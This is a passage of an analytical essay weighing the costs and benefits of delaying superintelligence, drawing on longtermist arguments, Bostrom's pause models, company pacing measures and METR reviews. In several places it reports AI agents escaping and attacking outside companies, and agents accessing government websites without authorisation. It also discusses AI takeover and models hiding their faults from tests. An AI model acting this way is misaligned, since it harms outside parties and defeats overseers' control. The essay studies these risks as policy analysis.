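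Thorstad thinks the best defence is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be lastingly safe once it ends. The table gives his estimates of the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of civilisation like the present one. The estimates are for a risk of 20% per century while the danger lasts.

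| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For the far future to count heavily, the period of danger has to be short and the risk afterward has to be tiny. Thorstad gives the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Putting great effort into surviving makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

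Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. But China and India each already hold more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as either country's government has now. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that each country would prefer others to pay for safety. A third reason is that humanity may settle other planets. This would protect against asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks.

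Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks. This possibility matters more than any other for deciding when to launch superintelligence. Superintelligence might detect engineered viruses early or help to prevent wars. But whoever controlled it, and their successors for thousands of centuries, would have to use it that way.

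The long-run case for delay therefore assumes good governance after the transition. Claiming that a billion years are at stake is inconsistent with expecting institutions to keep mishandling dangerous technologies.

A defender of the case can reply that lasting safety does not have to be likely. If there is a 1% chance that risk falls to one in ten million per century, the expected future is still about ten million years, and reducing launch risk by one percentage point adds about 100,000 years. This is a good reply, but it makes the result depend heavily on the 1%. Raising it to 2% would double the expected value of the future, while lowering launch risk from 20% to 19% would add only 1.25%. A delay that left worse institutions in charge could reduce the chance of lasting safety, and so do far more harm than its safety research did good.

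Even nine more centuries would be enough to affect the decision, because at ten billion lives per century they would contain 90 billion future people. A five-year delay could lead to at most about 310 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The table shows how many lives the delay would save on average by making the launch safer, leaving out background risk.

| Fall in launch risk, in percentage points | Only people alive now count | Nine more centuries also count | 10^24 future lives also count |
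|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80,000 | about 1 million | 10^19 |
| 1 | 80 million | about 1 billion | 10^22 |
| 10 | 800 million | about 10 billion | 10^23 |

If the delay lowers launch risk by ten percentage points, it saves more lives than it loses even if only people alive now count. If it lowers the risk by one point, it is worthwhile only if we also count future people, though counting nine centuries of them is enough. The case for delay depends on an astronomical number of future people only when the delay lowers the risk so little that we can hardly tell whether it lowers it at all.

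### If AI inherits the future

The writer Matthew Barnett accepts for the sake of argument that the future could be vast, but questions whether an AI takeover would destroy its value. AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build their own civilisation and spread across the galaxy, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind. An impartial utilitarian cares about well-being whatever kind of being has it. Barnett concludes that such a utilitarian has no automatic reason to delay AI, and that the usual argument for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

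He still thinks the death of everyone alive would be a disaster. But he counts it as a loss to existing people and weighs it against the lives AI medicine could save.

Some longtermists would accept part of this. Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes possible digital beings that would get much more well-being than people do from the same resources. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) warns that caring only about humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable and unwise.

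One reply to Barnett is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them might contain no well-being. Barnett thinks they probably will have morally important preferences, and many philosophers think that a computer could be conscious. But nobody knows, and if AI systems took over, the value of the whole future would depend on whether they are.

Another reply is that AI systems that seized power might care about nothing we would recognise as good. Human parents, by contrast, pass on many of their values because they share genes and a culture with their children. Barnett answers that AI systems learn from human writing and human training, and that their values could turn out better than ours. He thinks we should suspend judgement because there is so little evidence either way.

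Suppose a future run by AI would be worth k times as much as one run by humans. On Bostrom's assumptions, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk is then worth (1 − k) × 10 million years, which is five million years if k is 0.5 and 100,000 years if k is 0.99. Barnett can remove the long-run case for delay only if k is, on average, almost exactly 1 or higher, and not knowing k is no reason to assume that it is.

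There is also some reason to expect a lower figure. AI systems that took over would have killed or overpowered the people who built them, which suggests that they would care little about the well-being of others. AI successors that humans chose to create might be much better, but preventing a takeover does not rule them out.

Even if k were 1 on average, we would have a reason to avoid a takeover, because it could not be reversed. If people stay in control, they can still hand power to AI later, once they know more about its values and whether it is conscious. A critic could object that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution, but unlike a takeover, industrialisation did not take away humanity's later choices. But keeping the choice open is valuable only if someone is likely to use it well, and a dictatorship that never considered the interests of digital minds would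 waste it.

### Whether anyone can predict such distant effects

Nobody can trace the consequences of a law or an invention over thousands of years. Greaves and MacAskill consider several versions of this worry, including the possibility of outcomes nobody has thought of, and conclude that none defeats their argument. Extinction now would prevent anything people might do in a million years, and we can know this without predicting what they would do.

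That answer works better for asteroid detection than for delaying AI. Finding large asteroids very probably lowers the risk of extinction. A pause might lower launch risk through safety research, or raise it by moving development to less careful countries. Either way, the effect on the far future would be enormous, but we can't tell whether it would be good or bad until we estimate what the pause would do over the next few years. The quality of that estimate depends on how well we understand the danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk this century, so doubts about that risk may also weaken the case for longtermism.

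A related worry is fanaticism, which here means letting tiny chances of enormous benefits override nearly certain help. In an example from Thornley, someone spends $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe by making superintelligence safe, rather than on something certain to help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most serious objections. They reply that refusing to take such chances also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small. Many researchers put the risk from AI at several per cent, but the share of that risk that a particular delay would remove could still be tiny.

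### People who may never exist

Someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. On a person-affecting view, the second war is worse only because it kills the remaining 1%, since people who are never born aren't harmed.

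Many people's first reaction is closer to the person-affecting view. In survey experiments by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most participants did not consider extinction uniquely bad when the researchers simply asked them to compare catastrophes. More did when the researchers drew their attention to the long-term consequences. People's answers therefore depend on what they are thinking about, so neither side can claim that common sense supports its view.

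Barnett offers a different test, a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive has a hundred years in utopia and then dies peacefully, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two miserable years and a painful death, after which a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose utopia, and he is probably right. But that shows only that people do not put the survival of the species above everything else, and they could still accept some delay for its sake.

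Greaves and MacAskill argue that the far future matters even if we have no reason to create happy people. Superintelligence could fill it with miserable lives, and most people think it is wrong to create those. But the strict person-affecting view excludes nearly all future people, happy or miserable. A delay of several years would change when couples meet and conceive, and within a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have been born without the delay. Supporters of the view can add a rule against creating miserable lives, which would make the quality of the long-run future matter again, along with who controls superintelligence.

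### Acting without settling the question

Few people are certain that one of these views is correct. The simplest response is to follow whichever view seems most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result can depend on how we divide up the views. A person who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism would follow egoism if they split the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, because each version would get only 9%.

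Another method multiplies the importance of an outcome on each view by the probability that the view is correct, and adds up the results. This takes the stakes into account, but a view that is probably wrong can determine the answer if enough is at stake on it. Suppose we give the impersonal view a 1% chance of being right and expect 10^24 future lives. A five-year delay that lowered launch risk by 0.001 percentage points would count as saving 10^17 lives, far more than the 310 million deaths the delay could lead to. The method also assumes that different moral theories measure value on the same scale, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

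In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests imagining a parliament instead. Each moral view sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. In Bostrom's example, if someone gives utilitarianism a 10% chance and egoism 90%, their parliament might have them donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

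A view does not get more delegates because it implies that more is at stake, so the 10^24 lives at stake on the impersonal view would not be enough for its delegates to win every vote. But they could give up other things in exchange for the ones they care about most. In the example where launch risk starts at 20%, the person-affecting delegates want to wait about 11 years and the impersonal delegates 29. They might agree on a delay in between. Or the impersonal delegates might get a longer delay for the most capable systems by agreeing to exempt medical AI and to pay for faster clinical trials.

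This method also has problems. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe the original proposal as so underspecified that it is mostly unclear what such a parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament's preferences can be circular. One majority might prefer launching now to a short pause, another might prefer a short pause to a long one, and a third might prefer a long pause to launching now.

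The delegates are also limited to policies that real institutions could carry out. If a government could not restrict the most capable systems without also stopping medical AI, the delegates could not choose the compromise that protects patients.

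## Estimating how much safety the time would buy

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that launch risk falls by the same fraction every year. The actual decline depends on which systems researchers can study, how many people work on safety, and whether developers act on what they learn.

The formula can allow for this. If r(t) is the speed at which launch risk falls at time t, then launch risk after a delay is

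p0 · e^(−R)

where R is the sum of r(t) over the whole delay. Two delays of equal length can therefore have very different results. Starting from 20%, a two-year delay ends with a launch risk of 16.2% if the risk falls 10% a year, and 5% if it falls 50% a year. The common error is to count calendar months as months of safety work.

Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much AI progress a delay holds back. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. At that pace, a six-month pause would hold back as much progress as used to take almost a year.

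How much safety a delay buys also depends on when it starts. After METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. If they are right, a two-year delay starting in 2028 would begin after AI could replace those researchers.

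### Amodei's year or two and Anthropic's six weeks

In his September essay, Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This assumes that developers would spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If "greatly" means at least halving a launch risk of 20% within two years, the risk would have to fall by about 29% a year, almost three times the 10% annual reduction used in most of the examples so far.

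Amodei says he changed his mind because AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, and because OpenAI's agents escaped in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how training goes wrong.

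His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

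Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

Anthropic's own measures are more modest. To improve security and alignment, the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

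The AI Futures Project has modelled both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

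| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | no separate estimate | no separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | no separate estimate |

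These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The numbers are small because research continues during a delay. If Anthropic postpones one training run from November to January, its researchers keep improving algorithms and existing models in the meantime, so the January run will use better methods than the November run would have. A waiting period does more because it slows the research itself and applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

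Amodei's "year or two" is therefore consistent with the estimate of two to three days. The first is how much time he says the world needs, and the second is how much one of Anthropic's measures provides. Even the law he proposes would provide only a few months.

A short postponement can still be useful. If Anthropic's staff spend six weeks making it harder to steal the company's models, that lowers the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive when they would have anyway. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, so safety researchers can use a new model before capabilities researchers can.

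Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October investor filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the delay is probably real, though only Anthropic can say how its staff used the time.

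Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He expects it would take many years of slower development before anyone knew with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Both men are relying on judgement, and readers have no data for choosing between their views.

### Do companies turn extra time into safety?

The best example of a useful delay is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a group of models with strong hacking abilities. In a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but held off on general release until June, when it had better safeguards. In the meantime it gave them to a limited set of partners, and many companies used the time to secure their systems. Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting.

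This is Amodei's own account, but the mechanism is plausible. Everyone knew what the danger was, and engineers knew how to fix security flaws once they found them. Four months were enough to do a lot of that work.

OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. In early August it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its next model, Astra, and slowed its development, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). It halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety during the pause. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September.

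Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused training again, and then withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Astra was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied with its safeguards against unauthorised behaviour. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

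OpenAI was therefore willing to stop twice, and to give up a release at an awkward moment. But when it paused again in September, it said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the August pause had evidently not provided enough.

It is harder to tell whether time reduces misalignment, because nobody can measure misalignment well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident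 that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters a great deal for the value of delay. If risk is low because models are weak, it will rise as they get stronger. A company could report low risk year after year without making any progress on the problem that determines launch risk.

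In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on far more access to Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If outside experts and the company can disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a plan to stop there may fail even when everyone is honest.

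Better access for evaluators might help, but companies also want to protect their trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that evaluators at the leading companies do not yet have the full employee-like access they were promised.

The evidence supports a fairly high rate of safety progress on known, repairable problems such as security flaws, but no particular rate for the misalignment of much more capable systems. Someone who assumes 10% annual progress on launch risk as a whole should therefore also try 1% and 30%.

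### When safety work achieves the most

Bostrom's single-date model uses a constant rate of safety progress. In a later model, he lets the rate depend on whether a system capable of becoming superintelligent already exists and is ready for launch.

Before the system exists, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they do not know exactly how it will work. He expects moderate progress in this period. Once developers have the system, researchers can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, alter it and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. By then researchers will have solved the easier problems, so he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

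The following example uses invented rates to show how this changes the best length of time to wait. Launch risk is 20% when the system becomes available. The last column gives the launch risk at which another year of waiting stops lengthening the average life, assuming the more realistic death rate of 0.8% a year and no discounting.

| Time since the system became available | Assumed fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end of the period | Risk below which waiting no longer helps |
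|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 30% in total | 14% | 0.5% |
| Next 12 months | 40% in total | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Next 5 years | 10% a year | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| After that | 1% a year | Falls very slowly | 40% |

In the first 15 months, launch risk stays far above the level at which waiting stops helping, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. Launch risk falls below that level about halfway through the next five years, so the best wait is just under four years, compared with about 11 years if launch risk falls a steady 10% a year. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the best wait would be only 15 months.

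The same 15 months would reduce risk much less if they came before the system exists. With risk falling by 10% a year, they would lower launch risk from 20% to 17.5%, rather than to 8.4%.

Bostrom's own results have the same pattern. For many combinations of initial risk and rates of progress, the best pause after the system becomes available lasts from a few months to a few years. He then lets the decision-maker also choose how quickly to reach the system. In one scenario where reaching it would normally take five years, the best choice for some levels of risk is to launch after only 1.3 years, including the pause. He uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

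The slogan's advice to hurry before the system exists is less secure than its advice to pause afterwards. In the example above, hurrying is worthwhile at a death rate of 2.5%, because people are dying quickly while safety improves only moderately. At 0.8%, hurrying gains almost nothing, because each year saved is also a year of safety progress lost, and people would do better to add that year to the pause. Pausing once the system exists is worthwhile at both death rates.

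It also depends on Bostrom's assumption that there will be a burst of progress. He has good reason to expect one, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from plans for one. But a very capable system might also be better at hiding its faults, in which case the early months would produce false confidence.

Bostrom also does not expect the pause to be safe. AI systems just short of full deployment could spread the ability to make biological weapons or provoke a war. In his model, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the optimal pause only modestly, though greater dangers would shorten it more.

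### Letting tests decide the date

The length of a fixed pause does not change with what researchers discover during it. Bostrom therefore also considers a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is and runs a safety test every time its risk has fallen by another 20%. The chance that the system fails a test equals its actual risk of causing a catastrophe.

A system with a 20% risk passes such a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so passing hardly helps distinguish them. A system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time, so repeated tests soon reveal the danger. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. The expected delay is short in most of Bostrom's scenarios, but it is longer for systems that start out more dangerous.

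The METR reviewers' doubts suggest that real tests for misalignment may be less informative than Bostrom's. Bostrom acknowledges that a test is useful only if the people in charge would postpone the launch when the system failed it.

### Stopping when the pressure is greatest

A company following Bostrom's advice would have to pause just after building the most valuable product in history. Its investors would want it to start selling, and its government might want the system for military use. Each week of waiting would also give rivals more time to catch up.

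Bostrom thinks the length of this pause may nevertheless be easier to control than the date when the system arrives. Competition and technical difficulty largely determine that date, while a few leaders who by then understood the stakes could choose how long to pause. This is possible, but other companies would keep competing after one succeeded.

One recent reason for doubt is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. thezvi's post quotes the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who criticises the change. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would recognise this in time and then act on it.

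Governments have been less cautious than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

A lead over rivals gives a developer some time, but probably too little. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, or 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American pause of 15 months would be longer than either lead, although Chinese developers would catch up more slowly without new American models to copy.

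We can calculate how confident someone should be in a late pause before choosing to hurry. Suppose a slower approach would take five more years to reach the system, and launch risk would fall 10% a year during that time, from 20% to 11.8%. A 15-month pause after the system arrives would then reduce the remaining risk by 58%, as in the table.

| | Launch risk after hurrying | Launch risk after five slower years | Expected lives saved by the slower approach |
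|---|---|---|---|
| The late pause happens | 8.4% | 5.0% | about 275 million |
| The late pause does not happen | 20% | 11.8% | about 655 million |

The slower approach could lead to at most about 310 million deaths that AI would have prevented, so hurrying saves slightly more of the people alive now if the late pause is certain. Hurrying is far worse without the pause, and it is better only if the chance of the pause is above about 90%. If AI medicine could prevent only half of all deaths, the slower approach would be better even if the pause were certain.

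Very few people would say there is a 90% chance that today's companies and governments would stop for 15 months. Bostrom's advice to hurry first therefore suits a world with much more reliable institutions than ours. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case for the slower approach, as long as background risk stayed low.

### Pausing now, pausing later or slowing throughout

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries could then try to agree on a longer slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The AI Futures Project's broader plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

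One advantage of pausing early is that people can still control AI research. An early pause may also harm the economy less than expected. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI could drive years of growth even if development of the most advanced systems stopped, although the full benefits would require more data centres and other infrastructure.

The usual objection to a pause is that computing power would accumulate during it. Suppose developers stop large training runs for two years while chip factories keep working and the supply of computing power doubles every year. When the pause ends, developers have four times as much computing power as before. They may also have two years of algorithmic improvements, unless the pause covers research. They could then train a much more capable system in one step, without learning from the intermediate systems they would normally have built first.

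Faster progress after a pause could undo part of the delay, but probably not all of it. If a year's worth of ordinary progress took only three months after a two-year pause, the resulting systems would still arrive 15 months later than without the pause. Safety researchers would gain those 15 months but have only three months with the intermediate systems instead of twelve. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much they can learn from today's models.

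Governments could also prevent much of the build-up by limiting chip production or by requiring companies to use their chips to serve customers and do safety research. Companies with no new models to sell might buy fewer chips anyway. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so four times as many chips would not produce four times the progress.

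Algorithms are harder to restrict because they are ideas. For this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that does not restrict training. Developers would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The fingerprint would give an outsider proof of when the wait began, which Anthropic's voluntary version lacks.

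People who favour a later pause can repeat Amodei's argument about 2023, that the most dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems that don't exist yet, but it is weaker now than it was then. Problems with groups of agents, long tasks and memory are still hard to find in short tests. But researchers could use a pause now to study the July escape, a real case of agents cooperating to attack outside companies. They have not yet shown that they can prevent another.

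An early pause would also set a precedent. If it ended without visible results, people might reject the next one, as Bostrom fears. If it went well, companies and inspectors would have practised stopping at a stage when mistakes were not yet fatal. Lifland values even Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. A short pause with a stated task, such as securing models against theft, would be easier to defend afterwards than a long one meant only to gain time.

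Slowing throughout avoids some of the problems of both. Developers spend longer with each generation of models, so safety researchers can learn from each one, and there is no sudden jump at the end. It also does not depend on a single decision to stop at the worst moment. But a slowdown is harder to enforce than a full stop. An inspector can see that a computing centre is idle more easily than work out what share of its chips is being used to make AI more capable, and companies would have reasons to cheat for years.

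For someone who doubts that institutions could stop later, slowing down now is the better choice, with a full pause held in reserve. Slowing down requires preparation. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the United States should take inexpensive steps now so that it could slow automated AI research later if the danger proves real. That is sensible if the preparations take months, but if they take years, they may not be ready by 2027.

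The slowdown could also end when developers reach a safety milestone instead of on a fixed date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model.

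In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that the limits would help but that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki himself notes that perplexity does not measure improvements made after pretraining.

A milestone avoids the mistake of counting two years of waiting as two years of safety work, because time alone would not lift the limits. But companies that wanted to proceed would push for an easy milestone, and opponents of AI could choose one that nobody would ever reach.

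## Estimating what else the time could improve

Humanity could survive the arrival of transformative AI and still waste most of its future. A dictator might rule the world for a million years, or a rich and peaceful society might keep billions of conscious digital beings as property. If a delay made such outcomes less likely, that would be a second reason to wait, besides safety, and possibly a stronger one.

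### Survival multiplied by value

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the essays in *Better Futures* (2025), two of them with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research group Forethought. MacAskill thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives is roughly as important as ensuring that it survives.

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe by the value of the future given survival, measured as a share of the best future humanity could realistically achieve. MacAskill uses 80% for the chance and 10% for the value, which he says are close to his own views, so the expected value is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Raising the value given survival to 100% would bring it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

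That ratio compares complete solutions to two problems, and nobody has a complete solution to either. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his view, since we may be much worse at improving the distant future than at preventing disasters.

The ratio also depends heavily on the 10%. If both numbers were 80%, the two gains would be equal. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines these percentages using gambles. A future is worth 10% of the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Few people would give up a guaranteed peaceful and prosperous world for that gamble. Anyone who would refuse it values such a world at more than 10%, and should expect a smaller gain from improving it.

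Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the proportion by which each number changes. In the earlier example, five slower years cut launch risk from 20% to 11.8%, which raises the chance of survival by about a tenth, from 80% to 88.2%. If value given survival fell by a tenth over the same five years, from 10% to 9%, the delay would do slightly more harm than good, even without counting the people who died waiting. Nobody could measure a change that small, so we have to estimate it from what people would probably do with the time.

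Most of this matters only on the impersonal view. But if medicine let people live for 1,400 years, those alive today would spend most of their lives in whatever society followed the launch.

### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" that many people would call close to ideal, with a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, no war and very little animal suffering. They list ways it might still lose most of its possible value. Its citizens might own digital minds as we own software, or give them votes and soon be outnumbered by them and lose control of the government. The first country or company to reach other star systems might keep them. People might also be wrong about what makes a life good, and fill the galaxy with beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge.

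The people responsible might not notice, just as most people in slave-owning societies thought their way of life was normal. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are making the same kind of mistake now by raising tens of billions of farm animals a year in misery.

They illustrate the danger with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future is worth only 3% of the maximum, and fewer than one in a thousand is worth more than half. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth less than 7% of the maximum.

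Treating the five factors as independent makes the model very pessimistic, but a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about animals too. If all five always had the same score, the average future would be worth 17%, and about 13% of futures would be worth more than half. Better institutions could raise several factors at once, so governance quality may affect value given survival more than progress on any single problem does.

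A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, people who wanted a good future and kept correcting their mistakes would do much better than chance.

The lowest estimates of value given survival also rely on the contested assumption that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. On that assumption, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of the possible value is also hard to achieve on most views that put an upper limit on it, for example because even a little suffering would count heavily against an otherwise excellent future.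 Someone who thinks a happy, free and just solar system would be most of what we could hope for can reject their estimate, but should still worry about dictatorship and the mistreatment of digital minds, which could just as easily spoil a future on that scale.

### Dickens's case for a pause

The blogger Michael Dickens thinks a pause is the best single response to all these dangers. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, he lists problems that would remain even if AI did what its makers intended. They include coups carried out with AI, the treatment of animals and digital minds, moral error, and the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that gives people bargaining power. Solving one problem would leave the others, and failing to solve any one of them could be disastrous. A worldwide pause would give people more time to work on them all.

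In an earlier essay, *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens explains why he expects research without a pause to achieve too little. Some non-alignment problems resemble philosophical questions on which there has been very little progress in 300 years, and he does not expect much in the next ten. Each research project usually addresses only one problem. AI companies are trying to make their systems do what people intend, but Dickens thinks they are mostly ignoring non-alignment problems, apart from a weak effort by Anthropic on a few, such as the welfare of AI systems.

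He is probably right that research will not solve all of them within a decade. But if 300 years of philosophy achieved so little, another ten years may not achieve much either. The table shows how much this matters, assuming five independent problems and an invented 10% chance of solving each one in any decade of delay. Value is given as a share of the best possible future.

| Length of delay | Problems solved on average | Value if one failure ruins everything | Value if each failure halves it |
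|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 50 years | 2.0 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 100 years | 3.3 | 12% | 38% |
| 200 years | 4.4 | 52% | 73% |

If one failure ruins everything, a ten-year pause is almost useless. Only a delay of a century or more gives humanity a reasonable chance, by which time nearly everyone alive today would have died. If each failure only halves the value of the future, a ten-year pause raises that value by about 60%. So the more alarming version of Dickens's argument gives less support to the kind of pause that governments might agree to.

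The estimates in the table also depend on people spending the time on these problems. Dickens admits that they might not, because most people do not care about the welfare of wild animals or digital minds. One of his readers remarked that several companies and governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on the problems, but that none has done so. A pause would not by itself change their priorities.

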